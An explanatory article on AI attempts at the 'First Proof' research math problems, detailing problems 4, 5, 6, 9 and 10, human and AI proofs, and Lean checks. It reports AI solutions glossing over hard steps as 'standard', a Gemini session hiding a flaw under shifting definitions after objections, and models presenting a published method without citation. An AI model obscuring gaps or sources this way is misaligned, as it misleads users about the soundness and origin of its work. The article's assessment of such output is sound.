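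Referees of the later second batch found that AI solutions tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments", according to Abouzaid and colleagues. Some passages in OpenAI's February document raise the same concern. The attempt at problem 1 reaches the right answer, and much of its argument is short and easy to follow if the reader accepts a single proposition about how the random fields behave at very small scales. The proof of that proposition is described in the attempt as "a convenient repackaging" of estimates scattered through the literature, and it mostly cites whole sections of long papers. To verify it, a specialist would have to find the estimates, reconcile their conventions and confirm that together they imply the proposition.

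This may all be sound, since experts also write this way. But OpenAI withdrew its attempt at problem 2, which introduces its key ingredient in almost the same terms, as "a standard piece of local newform theory".

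## How were problems 4 and 6 solved?

A computer has checked versions of OpenAI's proofs of problems 4 and 6, so the evidence that they are correct no longer rests only on a few readers' opinions. These are the two accepted problems for which Google's Aletheia returned no answer. Problem 4 is an inequality about the spacing of polynomials' roots, and the model proved it very differently from the mathematicians who set it. Problem 6 asks for a large set of vertices that contains only a small part of a graph. The model used the same known technique as Daniel Spielman but arranged the argument differently.

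### Problem 4: combining polynomials

A polynomial is real-rooted if all its roots are real numbers. Problem 4 is about a way of combining two real-rooted polynomials p and q of the same degree n into a third, their finite free convolution p ⊞ q. Each one-to-one pairing of the roots of p with the roots of q gives a polynomial whose roots are the n sums of the paired roots, and p ⊞ q is the average of these polynomials over all possible pairings. An average of real-rooted polynomials can have non-real roots, but Joseph Walsh proved in 1922 that p ⊞ q is always real-rooted.

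The problem also needs a measure of how tightly the roots crowd together. For each root λᵢ, add up 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) over all the other roots λⱼ. This sum is the root's score. One can picture it as the net push on the root if the others repel it with a force that weakens in proportion to distance. Φ is the sum of the squared scores. It is large when some roots are close together and infinite when two coincide, so 1/Φ measures how well the roots are spread out. The question is whether

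1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q)

for all real-rooted p and q of the same degree, with leading coefficient 1.

In degree 2, let p = x² − 1, with roots ±1, and q = x² − 4, with roots ±2. The roots of p can be paired with those of q in two ways. Pairing 1 with 2 and −1 with −2 gives the sums 3 and −3, which are the roots of x² − 9. The other pairing gives −1 and 1, which are the roots of x² − 1. The average of these two polynomials is x² − 5, with roots ±√5.

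The roots of p are 2 apart, so their scores are 1/2 and −1/2. This makes Φ(p) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and 1/Φ(p) = 2. The same calculation gives 8 for q and 10 for p ⊞ q. Since 2 + 8 = 10, the two sides are equal. They are always equal in degree 2, because 1/Φ is then twice the variance of the roots, and variances add under the convolution.

Degree 3 is still manageable by hand. Shifting all the roots by the same amount doesn't change the gaps, so one can assume that they sum to zero and write the polynomial as x³ − sx + r. A short calculation then gives

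1/Φ = 2s/9 − 3r²/(2s²).

The convolution of two such cubics adds their values of s and their values of r. The term 2s/9 therefore adds exactly, and it remains to show that the amount subtracted for the new cubic is at most the sum of the two old amounts. The new ratio r/s is a weighted average of the two old ratios, so its square is at most the larger of their squares, which proves the inequality.

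The inequality can be far from an equality. The cubic x³ − 3x + 2 has a double root at 1, so its 1/Φ is zero. Combining it with itself gives x³ − 6x + 4, which has three distinct roots and a 1/Φ of 2/3.

This method fails in degree 4. The constant term of the convolution includes a sixth of the product of the two polynomials' x² coefficients, so the coefficients no longer simply add. Higher degrees have more of these mixed terms, and the formula for Φ in terms of the coefficients becomes a more complicated fraction, so a proof that covers all degrees needs a different idea.

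### The classical inequality behind it

The conjecture came from probability theory. Finite free probability replaces probability distributions with real-rooted polynomials, and the addition of independent random variables with the convolution (Hashemi and Hyun, 2026, *When Finite Free Curves Split*). In 2015, Dimitri Shlyakhtenko suggested that Stam's inequality, a classical result about sums of random variables, should have an analogue for these polynomials.

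In the classical setting, the score of a random variable X with density ρ is ρ′/ρ, and its Fisher information I(X) is the average of the squared score. For a Gaussian variable, I(X) is one divided by the variance. Stam's inequality is 1/I(X + Y) ≥ 1/I(X) + 1/I(Y) for independent X and Y, with equality when both are Gaussian. In the polynomial version, the Hermite polynomials (x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x, and so on) give equality. Every quadratic with two distinct roots is a shifted and rescaled Hermite polynomial, which also explains why degree 2 always gives equality.

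Nelson Blachman's 1965 proof of Stam's inequality relies on a single identity. Let Z = X + Y. The score of Z at a value z is the average score of X over all the ways that X and Y can add up to z, and the same holds for Y. So for any numbers a and b, (a + b) times the score of Z is the average of a times the score of X plus b times the score of Y. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. After squaring and averaging over z, the cross term vanishes because the scores are independent and average to zero, leaving

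(a + b)² I(Z) ≤ a² I(X) + b² I(Y).

Choosing a = 1/I(X) and b = 1/I(Y) gives Stam's inequality.

The obstacle in problem 4 is that polynomials have nothing like "all the ways that X and Y can add up to z". In the degree 2 example, √5 is not the sum of a root of p and a root of q. The roots have no joint distribution, so there is no obvious average to take.

GPT-5.2 Pro ran into this obstacle when the First Proof team tested it. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, its answer was the only one in their trials to attempt the general case in degree 4 and above, and it planned to carry out Blachman's proof. To get a suitable probability space, the model wrote r = p ⊞ q as the average characteristic polynomial of the sum of two matrices, a fixed one whose eigenvalues are the roots of p and a randomly rotated one whose eigenvalues are the roots of q. This description is correct, but the model then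 claimed that one can read off Φ(r) from the residues of (r′/r)′ at the roots of r.

The model asserted without details that the calculus of residues would finish the proof. A residue at a root λ is the coefficient of 1/(x − λ) near that root. Since r′/r is the sum of the terms 1/(x − λᵢ), its derivative is minus the sum of the terms 1/(x − λᵢ)². The residues of this derivative are therefore all zero and contain no information about Φ.

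The attempt would have failed even without this error. It ignores real-rootedness and, as Srivastava pointed out, never mentions the scores of p and q, which the inequality compares with the score of r.

### The human proof of problem 4

Srivastava, Jorge Garza-Vargas and Zack Stier kept Blachman's outline but replaced his average with a derivative. They started with the operator exp(−(t/2) d²/dx²), a form of the heat equation run backwards. When it is applied to a polynomial of any degree and t increases from zero, each root starts to move with a velocity equal to its score. For example, x² − 1 becomes x² − 1 − t, whose roots ±√(1 + t) each move outward at an initial speed of 1/2, the size of their scores.

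The convolution commutes with this flow. Running the flow on p for time at and on q for time bt has the same effect as running it on p ⊞ q for time (a + b)t. Now let J be the Jacobian of the convolution, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the roots of p ⊞ q respond to small movements of the roots of p and q. Comparing velocities at t = 0 gives

J(a × scores of p, b × scores of q) = (a + b) × scores of p ⊞ q.

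This is Blachman's identity with J in place of the average. Blachman's argument finishes by using the fact that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. This proof instead uses the fact that J never lengthens the vectors in question: if the movements u of p's roots and v of q's roots each sum to zero, as scores always do, then |J(u, v)|² ≤ |u|² + |v|².

Proving this takes most of the work. Because variances add under the convolution, one can move the original roots along a straight line w = (u, v), differentiate the variances twice, and obtain

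|Jw|² = |w|² − Σ γᵢ wᵀHᵢw.

Here γ₁, …, γₙ are the roots of p ⊞ q from largest to smallest, and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of γᵢ with respect to the original roots. It remains to show that the sum being subtracted is never negative.

The next step uses real-rootedness. A polynomial in several variables is hyperbolic if it has only real roots along every line in some fixed direction. Heinz Bauschke and three co-authors proved in 2001 that the sum of the k largest roots of such a polynomial is a convex function, meaning that it never curves downwards. Any weighted sum of the roots in which larger roots have larger weights is therefore also convex. By Walsh's theorem, the formula for the convolution defines a hyperbolic polynomial if one treats the roots of p and q as variables. Taking the current values γᵢ as the weights shows that the sum is at least zero. The final choice of a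 and b is the same as Blachman's.

Walsh, Blachman and Bauschke had supplied important parts of the argument long before. The use of the Jacobian to relate the scores was new, and Garza-Vargas, Srivastava and Stier (2026) call it a key conceptual contribution of their paper, *Finite Free Information Inequalities*.

### What experts said about OpenAI's proof

The same paper assesses OpenAI's attempt, making Srivastava an exception among the problem authors, who have generally not commented on the company's proofs. In the September 2026 version, Garza-Vargas and colleagues describe the proof as "significantly different from ours". They have read it and believe it is correct, though they did not check every line. They add that Archon, an AI system that translates written proofs into the language Lean, has formalised it. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic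 and established results.

Together these checks are much stronger evidence than the informal consensus of February. The specialists found that the argument makes sense, and the Lean version covers the lines they skipped. The Lean version leaves little doubt about the argument's substance, but it doesn't show that the text OpenAI posted was complete enough for a journal, because formalising a proof can involve filling small gaps.

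Garza-Vargas and colleagues do not explain how the two proofs differ. OpenAI's proof must use real-rootedness somewhere, because the inequality fails without it. It might still follow Blachman's outline, but relate the scores in some other way. The difference is evidence against a leak, since a model that had learned the human solution would be more likely to reproduce its method.

So far, the human proof has been more useful to other mathematicians. Hashemi and Hyun used its Jacobian to determine when the inequality becomes an equality, and Garza-Vargas and colleagues independently did the same in their revision. For polynomials with distinct roots, equality holds only when both are shifted and rescaled Hermite polynomials. *Spectral Structure in Finite Free Information Inequalities and p-Stam Phase Transitions* (2026) studies the inequality with the squares in Φ replaced by another power.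 It conjectures that the inequality holds for powers above 1 and up to 2, and reports counterexamples for every larger power tested. If that is right, the power in problem 4 is the largest for which the inequality holds. No comparable work based on OpenAI's argument has surfaced.

### Problem 6: light sets of vertices

A graph is a set of vertices, some of which are joined by edges. If each vertex is given a number, the energy of the graph is the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the numbers at the two ends. The Laplacian L is the matrix for which this energy equals xᵀLx, where x is the list of numbers. Each diagonal entry of L is the number of edges at a vertex, and each edge contributes −1 in the two corresponding positions off the diagonal.

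A set S of vertices is ε-light if, for every assignment of numbers to the vertices, the edges with both ends in S have at most a fraction ε of the total energy. In matrix terms, εL − L_S has no negative eigenvalues, where L is the Laplacian of the whole graph and L_S is the Laplacian of the same graph with only the edges inside S kept. Spielman asked whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every graph on n vertices has, for every ε between 0 and 1, an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices.

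The condition is strict because it must hold for every choice of numbers. Take the complete graph on 100 vertices, in which every pair is joined, and let ε = 0.1. Suppose S has s vertices. Put 1 on one vertex of S, −1 on another, and 0 everywhere else. Each of these two vertices has 98 edges to vertices numbered 0, each with energy 1. The edge between the two has energy 4, so the total is 200. By the same calculation, the edges inside S have total energy 2s. S is light only if 2s is at most a tenth of 200, so S can have at most 10 vertices. Every set of 10 vertices is light, because no other choice of numbers puts a larger share of the energy inside S.

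In this example the largest light set has exactly εn vertices, but c cannot be as large as 1 in general. Suppose a graph is made of n/2 separate edges. If S contains both ends of an edge, assigning 1 to one end and 0 to every other vertex puts all the energy on an edge inside S, so S is not ε-light for any ε below 1. A light set therefore contains at most one end of each edge, so it has at most n/2 vertices. Letting ε approach 1 shows that c is at most 1/2, the bound that GPT-5.2 Pro proved instead of answering the question.

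The same limit appears for small ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the graph consists of separate complete graphs on 19 vertices. Two vertices from the same complete graph already have too much energy between them, so the set can include only one vertex from each. This gives a total of slightly more than half of εn.

### Why random choice is not enough

A natural first attempt is to put each vertex into S at random with probability q. Both ends of an edge land in S with probability q², so for any fixed choice of numbers, the edges inside S have, on average, a fraction q² of the energy. Setting q = √ε seems to give an ε-light set of about √ε × n vertices, which is more than the problem asks for.

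In the complete graph on 100 vertices, that would be about 32 vertices, but the true maximum is 10. The average is correct for numbers chosen before S. Once S is known, one can choose numbers that concentrate the energy inside it, and a light set must satisfy the energy bound for those numbers too.

A smaller q reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a graph has a million vertices joined in 500,000 separate pairs, with ε = 0.1 and q = 0.01. Each edge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up inside S, so about 50 edges do, and any one of them is enough to violate the condition. In this graph, deleting one end of each bad edge fixes the problem. In a general graph, the excess may come from many edges that are harmless on their own, and it is not clear which vertices to delete.

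Mathematicians have powerful theorems about sums of independent random matrices, but the matrices here are not independent, because choosing a vertex adds all the edges between it and its chosen neighbours to S at once. The standard bounds also tend to get worse as the matrices grow, while the problem asks for one constant that works for graphs of any size.

*An Attempt at "First Proof"* (2026) describes how a researcher working with Gemini got stuck at this point. The model responded to objections with new variations that hid the flaw under "funny-looking definitions", until the researcher gave up. One untried idea was to adapt a theorem of Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava to matrices that depend on each other. Gemini 3.0 Deep Think did no better in the First Proof team's own trials. Its claimed proof made some correct statements but was very vague about how to finish, and Spielman thought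 the approach was unlikely to work.

### Spielman's proof

Spielman builds S one vertex at a time and shows that a good next choice always exists. The proof begins by rescaling the matrices so that the Laplacian of the whole graph acts as the identity. S is then ε-light exactly when the largest eigenvalue of its rescaled Laplacian is at most ε.

To control that eigenvalue, Spielman adapts the BSS barrier method, which one of OpenAI's prompts named. The method uses a number u larger than all the eigenvalues λᵢ and tracks the sum of the terms 1/(u − λᵢ). A term becomes very large when its eigenvalue gets close to u, so keeping the sum below a fixed limit keeps every eigenvalue safely below u. Each step raises u slightly, which lowers the sum, and then adds a vertex that increases the sum by no more than it fell.

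In the earlier example with a million vertices and ε = 0.1, u starts at ε/2 = 0.05 and rises by 21/n = 0.000021 at each step. After εn/42 steps, or about 2,380, u reaches 0.1. The eigenvalues are still below u, so S is ε-light. In general, this gives c = 1/42.

The original barrier includes all n eigenvalues. They all start at zero, so each contributes 1/0.05 = 20, for a total of 20 million, which is far too much for this argument. But S never has more than about 2,380 vertices, so almost all of its eigenvalues remain zero. Spielman counts only the largest 2,380, which reduces the starting total to 47,600, just within the limit of n/21.

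This change requires limiting a second quantity, the total leverage score of the edges leaving S. The leverage score of an edge is the largest share of the total energy that the edge can have under any choice of numbers. It is 1 for a separate edge and 0.02 for an edge of the complete graph on 100 vertices. Spielman keeps the total for the edges leaving S to at most four times the number of vertices in S, because otherwise the next vertex might add too much through its edges to S.

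An averaging argument shows that some vertex satisfies both conditions. Among the vertices not yet in S, the leverages of a vertex's edges to the others add up to less than 2 on average, so more than half of the vertices have a total of at most 4 and are safe choices for leverage. A similar but longer calculation shows that at least half are safe for the barrier, so the two groups must overlap.

### OpenAI's proof by colouring

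OpenAI's proof, on pages 31 to 34 of its document, also uses a BSS barrier, but it builds many sets at once by colouring vertices. Althöfer (2026) summarises the proof and improves its constant in *Milking the pages 31–34 proof for First Proof Q6*.

For a million vertices and ε = 0.1, the proof uses 16/ε = 160 colours and colours a quarter of the vertices, one at a time. It tracks one matrix, the sum of the rescaled edges whose two ends have the same colour. At each step it chooses an uncoloured vertex and a colour for it that keep the matrix's eigenvalues below the barrier.

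At the end, the matrix is the sum of 160 parts, one for each colour, and none of the parts has a negative eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues of the whole matrix are at most ε, the eigenvalues of each part are too, so the vertices of each colour form an ε-light set. With 250,000 coloured vertices and 160 colours, some colour has at least 1,563 vertices.

Colouring makes it much easier to find a safe step. There are always at least 750,000 uncoloured vertices and 160 colours for each, which gives at least 120 million choices. An edge from an uncoloured vertex to a coloured one matters only if the uncoloured vertex is given the same colour, so each such edge counts for just one of the 160 colours. A typical choice therefore has a tiny effect.

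The barrier method assigns each choice a non-negative number, and a choice is safe if its number is below 1. The average of these numbers is at most (20 million + 10 million)/120 million, or 1/4, where the 20 million is the starting value of the full barrier and the 10 million comes from the small amount by which u rises at each step. Since the average is below 1, at least one choice must be safe.

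Spielman had only about a million choices at each step, so the averaging argument would have failed with a barrier of 20 million. His proof therefore counts only some of the eigenvalues and keeps track of leverage scores. OpenAI's proof uses colours, which multiply the number of choices by 160, so it can use the original barrier without leverage scores and is simpler as a result.

The proof's stated constant, 1/256, is worse than Spielman's 1/42, but only because the model chose its parameters cautiously. They gave an average of 1/4, when anything below 1 would have been enough. Althöfer kept every lemma but used 4/ε colours instead of 16/ε and coloured a third of the vertices instead of a quarter, which gave 1/20. A later version with a more careful calculation gives 3/40, more than three times Spielman's constant.

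| Proof | Constant c | Size guaranteed for a million vertices and ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1/256 | 391 |
| Spielman | 1/42 | 2,381 |
| Althöfer, first version | 1/20 | 5,000 |
| Althöfer, further version | 3/40 | 7,500 |

The best possible constant is still unknown, but it lies between these values and 1/2. For a million vertices and ε = 0.1, the example with groups of 19 shows that no proof can guarantee a set of more than about 52,600 vertices. Spielman asked only whether some positive constant exists, so the weaker constant does not count against OpenAI's answer.

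No public comment by Spielman on this proof has been found, but Archon has also formalised it. The code repository *Archon-FirstProof-problem6-augmentation*, by frenzymath, extends that work to the 1/20 and 3/40 versions, which together cost about $50 to formalise. Lean can only confirm that a proof matches its formal statement, so a person still has to check that the statement means what Spielman intended. That is easy here because the definition of an ε-light set is short. Google DeepMind has published its own formal version of the question, *First Proof, Theorem 6*, which follows the original wording closely.

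### How original was the proof of problem 6?

The barrier method was well known, and the model may have got it from the hint in OpenAI's prompt. The quoted part of that prompt does not mention using colours, the step that makes the proof simpler than Spielman's. If nobody suggested it elsewhere, the model found that step itself.

Dividing vertices into colour classes and taking the largest class is a standard way to find a big set in a graph. The original step is combining this with the barrier, where the colours also serve as extra choices at every step. A specialist would probably recognise both ingredients immediately, and the whole argument takes only four pages, so the hint matters more than it would in a longer proof. Someone who knows to use a barrier still needs one good idea, followed by a fairly standard calculation. Without the hint, they would first have to give up on random selection,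 which the researcher working with Gemini never quite did.

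## What was proved in problems 5, 9 and 10?

OpenAI's other three accepted attempts answer questions closely related to published work. OpenAI did not describe its methods for these attempts in its announcement, and no specialist comparison of its proofs with the human ones has surfaced. But several other proofs of the same results are public, and they are similar enough to each other to suggest what OpenAI's proofs probably contain.

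### Problem 5: connectivity with symmetry

Topologists build complicated shapes by gluing together spheres of different dimensions. A spectrum is a version of a space in which topologists can raise or lower all the dimensions at will, which makes many calculations easier. A spectrum is n-connective if it can be built from spheres of dimension n and higher.

A G-spectrum is, roughly, a spectrum on which a finite group G acts. For each subgroup H, the geometric fixed points of a G-spectrum form an ordinary spectrum that describes the part H leaves in place. For a sphere, they are the sphere formed by the points that H fixes.

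G can act on the building blocks too, so there is more than one sensible notion of connectivity for G-spectra. The slice version uses spheres that come from permutations. Each starts with a finite set whose elements G permutes. The space with one coordinate axis for each element, which G also permutes, becomes a sphere when a point at infinity is added, and the sphere's dimension is the size of the set. A G-spectrum is slice n-connective if it can be built from such spheres of dimension n or more, including those that come from subgroups of G. In *The Equivariant Slice Filtration*, Hill (2011) writes that this way of sorting G-spectra was essential when he, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel solved the Kervaire invariant one problem, a long-standing question about high-dimensional manifolds.

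Andrew Blumberg's question adds a restriction by allowing only the permutations on a consistent list, called a transfer system. For each subgroup H and each subgroup K of H, the list specifies whether H may permute the cosets of K, the equal-sized pieces into which K divides H. These lists come from algebra, where they record which multiplicative operations, called norms, a ring with G-symmetry has. The solver has to define slice connectivity using only the allowed permutations, and then find a way to determine it from the geometric fixed points.

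The answer by Blumberg, Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson, which Abouzaid and colleagues published with the other human solutions, fits on one line. An orbit is a set in which the group can move any element to any other. For each subgroup H, let m(H) be the size of the largest orbit that the transfer system allows. A G-spectrum is slice n-connective exactly when, for every H,

m(H) × (connectivity of the geometric fixed points of H) ≥ n.

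The smallest interesting case is the group with two elements, whose only subgroups are itself and the trivial one. A transfer system for this group either allows it to swap two axes or does not. Let n = 3. The trivial subgroup always has m = 1, so the spectrum must be 3-connective when the group action is ignored. If the system allows swaps, the whole group has m = 2, and the spectrum's geometric fixed points for the whole group must be 2-connective, because 2 is the smallest integer whose double is at least 3. If the system forbids swaps, the whole group has m = 1, and these geometric fixed points must be 3-connective.

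Ordinary three-dimensional space with a point at infinity is a 3-sphere. The group can act linearly on the space in four ways, up to a change of coordinates.

| What the group does to space | Fixed points | Slice 3-connective if swaps are allowed? | Slice 3-connective if swaps are forbidden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3-sphere | Yes | Yes |
| Reflects it in a plane | 2-sphere | Yes | No |
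| Turns it halfway round a line | Circle | No | No |
| Reflects it through a point | Two points | No | No |

The transfer system matters only for the reflection in a plane. Swapping two of the three axes is such a reflection, so this sphere is a building block when the system allows swaps.

A counting argument proves one half of the theorem. Suppose a building block comes from an allowed set with at least n elements. A point stays fixed if its coordinates are equal along each orbit, so the dimension of the fixed sphere is the number of orbits. No orbit has more than m elements, so m times the number of orbits is at least n. In the reflection example, the set has a swapped pair and a single element, so there are two orbits, and 2 × 2 ≥ 3.

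The other half of the proof starts with a G-spectrum that satisfies all the inequalities and builds it from the right spheres. A standard construction called isotropy separation splits the spectrum into a part that comes from smaller subgroups and a part that only the geometric fixed points of the whole group can detect. Induction handles the first part. The second is made of pieces that look like ordinary k-spheres, where k × m(G) ≥ n. Each piece can be replaced with the sphere that comes from k orbits of the largest allowed size, because that sphere has dimension k × m(G), which is at least n, and its fixed points are the same k-sphere.

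*A new formulation of the equivariant slice filtration with applications to Cₚ-slices* (Hill and Yarnall, 2017) had already proved the case in which the transfer system allows every permutation. In that case, m(H) is the number of elements of H. Blumberg, Hill and Lawson write that their proof "is essentially that of" the earlier theorem, so the new work is mainly finding the right replacement for the size of H and checking that the old argument still works.

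Aletheia's accepted proof reaches the same theorem by the same outline and presents it as a generalization of Hill and Yarnall's result. It differs from the human proof mainly in the last step, where it uses the comparison of spheres above instead of known facts about algebraic objects called Mackey functors. Blumberg saw Hill and Yarnall's outline in the public models' best answers too, and OpenAI's proof very probably follows it.

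If so, its correctness depends on details that are easy to get slightly wrong. According to Blumberg, ChatGPT's answer was "breezy" about the setting it worked in, so some of its later statements lacked hypotheses. It also used Hill and Yarnall's notion of a "geometric" object without defining it. Gemini only sketched the harder half.

The question was also ambiguous, according to experts whom Feng and colleagues consulted. One version of Aletheia used what they describe as an archaic definition of the slice filtration. Reviewers classed its answer as a misinterpretation and did not check the mathematics further.

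The archaic definition was probably the original one from the Kervaire work, which also allows certain spheres with one dimension removed. For example, two swapped pairs of axes give a 4-sphere, and removing one fixed dimension leaves the half-turn sphere from the table. That sphere is slice 3-connective under the original definition if the group may swap axes, but not under the modern one. A solver who used the original definition could therefore prove a true theorem that contradicts the expected one.

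### Problem 9: scaling factors and rank

Problem 9 comes from computer vision, where a 3×4 matrix describes a camera by converting positions in space into positions in a photograph. Taking one row from each of four cameras, where a camera can be chosen more than once, forms a 4×4 matrix. Each choice of four cameras gives 3⁴ = 81 such matrices, and their determinants make up a block. Five cameras give 5⁴ = 625 blocks. Five of these blocks use one camera four times and contain only zeros, because a camera has three rows, so every matrix repeats a row.

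Each of the other 620 blocks is then multiplied by its own nonzero factor. Unknown factors like these arise in practice because photographs determine such a block only up to scale. Joe Kileel asked for polynomial equations that detect whether the factors split, meaning that the factor for cameras α, β, γ and δ is a product u(α)v(β)w(γ)x(δ). For five cameras, 20 numbers would then determine all 620 factors. The equations must not depend on the cameras, and their degree must not grow with the number of cameras.

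A 2×2 matrix shows why such equations might exist. If all four entries are 1, the rows are equal and the matrix has rank 1. Multiplying the top row's entries by 2 and 6, and the bottom row's by 1 and 3, gives a determinant of 2 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 0, so the rank is still 1. These four factors split into row factors 2 and 1 and column factors 1 and 3. If the bottom row's 3 were a 4, the determinant would be 2 and the factors would not split. So for this matrix, the factors split exactly when a single equation holds, namely that the determinant is zero.

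Kileel's solution, joint work with Daniel Miao and Gilad Lerman, does the same with rank 4. It arranges all the determinants in a table, called a "flattening" of the four-dimensional array. The table has one row for each row of each camera and one column for each choice of the other three rows, so five cameras give 15 rows and 15³ = 3,375 columns.

If three rows of a 4×4 matrix are fixed, its determinant is a weighted sum of the four entries in the remaining row. Every column of the table is therefore a combination of the four columns of the matrix made by stacking all the cameras. This means the table has rank at most 4, so its 5×5 minors (the determinants of the entries where five chosen rows meet five chosen columns) are all zero. There are four such tables, because any of the four row positions in the determinant can supply the table's rows.

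These minors are the equations Kileel wanted. They always have degree 5, and their formulas don't involve the cameras. Five cameras give more than 40 quintillion of them, but the problem does not limit the number.

If the factors split, applying them to the blocks only multiplies whole rows and columns of each table by nonzero numbers. This leaves the rank unchanged, so the minors stay zero. It is harder to prove the converse, that the factors must split if all the minors are still zero after the scaling.

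Kileel and his co-authors prove the converse with a few carefully chosen minors. They first adjust the factors, without affecting the question, so that every block using camera 1 exactly three times has factor 1. One minor then equals

s × λ × (λ − λ′),

where λ and λ′ are the factors of two blocks that use camera 1 twice, and s depends only on the cameras. The minor is zero and λ is not, so if s is not zero either, λ and λ′ must be equal. Repeating this shows that all the blocks using camera 1 exactly twice have the same factor, c. Similar minors give c² for blocks that use camera 1 once and c³ for the remaining nonzero blocks. Factors with this pattern split.

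The proof still has to show that s is not zero, and it does so by computing s for one random choice of cameras. Since s is a polynomial in the cameras' entries, one nonzero value proves that it is nonzero for almost all cameras. This is enough because the problem concerns only generic cameras.

The best answer from a public model in the First Proof team's trials used the same equations but proved the converse differently, by studying which rescalings leave a typical four-dimensional subspace in place. Kileel found the answer's last step "somewhat fidgety".

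Aletheia also used the 5×5 minors but proved the converse in yet another way. In a table of rank 4, the rows belonging to each camera span a three-dimensional space. Two such spaces inside a four-dimensional one share at least a plane, just as two planes through the same point in ordinary space share at least a line. By comparing two cameras on this shared plane, Aletheia showed that the ratio of their factors is the same whichever other three cameras complete the block. This separates out u, and the same argument in the other positions gives v, w and x.

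All three proofs use the same equations, so OpenAI's almost certainly does too. Its proof of the converse is harder to guess, since the three existing ones are quite different.

A related theorem appears in Miao, Lerman and Kileel's 2024 paper about trifocal tensors, the corresponding arrays for three cameras at a time. According to *Trifocal Tensors in Three-View Geometry* (2026), other methods now dominate the practical reconstruction of scenes from photographs, but trifocal tensors are still important for theory, calibration and checking results. Kileel wrote that a model that found and understood the 2024 paper would have "a warm-start" on his question. A solver could get from it the idea of looking at the ranks of flattenings, which is the key to finding the equations, but would still have to prove the converse for four cameras.

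### Problem 10: solving a large system cheaply

Tamara Kolda's problem concerns one step in fitting a model to a large data array with missing entries. Suppose the array records 1,000 blood markers for 1,000 patients at 100 time points. It has 100 million entries, of which researchers have observed q = 100,000. They describe the data with r = 10 patterns. Each pattern is a curve over time, multiplied by a weight for each patient and a weight for each marker.

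A common way to fit such a model is to solve for the curves, the patient weights and the marker weights in turn, repeatedly, holding the other two fixed each time. Problem 10 is about the step that solves for the curves. A 100×100 kernel matrix K encodes how strongly the values at nearby times should resemble each other. With n = 100 times and r = 10 patterns, this step means solving 1,000 linear equations in nr = 1,000 unknowns.

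A standard direct solver takes on the order of 1,000³, or a billion, operations. Forming the system's matrix first takes about 100 billion, because the matrix has a million entries and each observation contributes to all of them.

The solution must use the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, which never forms the matrix. The method starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. Each iteration multiplies the system's matrix by one vector, and the result determines how far to move the guess and in which direction to move next. The method chooses directions so that a new step does not undo the progress of earlier ones. A preconditioner is an easily inverted approximation to the matrix, and a good one reduces the number of iterations. Kolda and her co-author Johannes Brust transformed the system to make it better behaved, then used the matrix's diagonal as the preconditioner.

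The cost of each iteration depends on how one carries out the multiplication. Write the current vector as a 100×10 table V, with a row for each time and a column for each pattern. The product then takes four steps:

1. Multiply K by V, which takes 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 operations and gives a row of ten numbers for each time.
2. For each observed entry, combine the row for its time with the ten weights for its patient and marker. This gives one number per observation and takes 100,000 × 10 = 1 million operations.
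3. For each observed entry, multiply its ten weights by that number and add them to a running total for its time, which takes another million operations.
4. Multiply K by the totals, which takes 100,000 operations.

This comes to about 2.2 million operations per iteration. The missing entries never enter the calculation because the system measures the model's fit only where there is data. A small extra term that keeps the curves smooth reuses the result of step 1 and adds almost no computation. Fifty iterations would take about 110 million operations, roughly a thousandth of the number needed to form the matrix and solve the system directly.

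Kolda's own method also uses only the observed entries, but each iteration takes about 200 million operations. It writes out a 100-number row for each of the 100,000 observations and multiplies every row by V. Because there are only 100 different times, only 100 of the rows are distinct, and the method computes each product about a thousand times. The more efficient method computes each of the 100 products once and looks them up.

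| Method | Forming the matrix | Solving the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 100 billion | 1 billion |
| Kolda and Brust | Not needed | 200 million per iteration |
| Multiplying by K first | Not needed | 2.2 million per iteration |

Kolda preferred the best public-model answer to her own because it required less computation. She wrote that its main insight was "obvious in hindsight", but that she had not seen it herself. Her solution included the transformation of the system, which the model's answer lacked, but the question did not require it.

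Each iteration can take fewer than 2.2 million operations. Feng and colleagues report that one version of Aletheia found a preparatory calculation that makes the number of operations per iteration independent of the number of observations. One way to do this is to combine all the observations at each time into a single 10×10 table in advance. That takes about 10 million operations once, after which each iteration takes about 210,000. The savings make up for the extra preparation after about five iterations.

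OpenAI's answer to problem 10 was judged likely correct, but the problem is so open-ended that this does not show how good the answer is. A correct answer could be as slow as Kolda's or a thousand times faster per iteration. Both public models found the faster multiplication from a single prompt, so OpenAI's stronger model probably did too.

### The uncited paper behind problem 10

Kolda explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* how she learned that the public models' idea was not new. Neither model cited a source, but their answers were so similar that she suspected the idea was already known. She searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found Airola and Pahikkala (2016), *Fast Kronecker product kernel methods via generalized vec trick*.

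The Kronecker product of two matrices A and B is a much larger matrix, formed by replacing each entry of A with a copy of B multiplied by that entry. An old identity called the vec trick lets one multiply this large matrix by a vector using only A and B. Airola and Pahikkala extended the trick to cases that need only some of the large matrix's rows and columns. Problem 10 needs only the rows for the observed entries.

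They developed the method for machine learning on pairs of objects, which is not Kolda's field. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020) gives its running time. For 100,000 pairs made from 100 objects of one kind and 1,000 of another, a multiplication takes about 110 million operations instead of 10 billion. The method was well established in machine learning before Kolda came across it, and researchers there still build on it, for example in *Scalable Pairwise Kernel Learning with Stochastic Vec Trick* (2026).

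Kolda cites the answers to her problem as an example of AI systems "plagiarizing existing literature". The missing citation is a fault under First Proof's criterion, but it is less clear whether the models copied. The trick amounts to doing two multiplications in the right order, and a capable solver could find it without having read the paper. Two systems that both looked for the order that needs the least computation would also produce similar answers. A reader can't tell from a finished answer whether a model remembered an idea or worked it out independently, and the model's account of where the idea came from may be unreliable.

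The citation matters in either case because with it Kolda would have known immediately that the method already had a name, an analysis and ten years of further work, and Airola and Pahikkala would have received their credit. She still counted the problem as solved, so the scholarship requirement did not decide the result in practice.

### Do proofs this close to the literature count as original?

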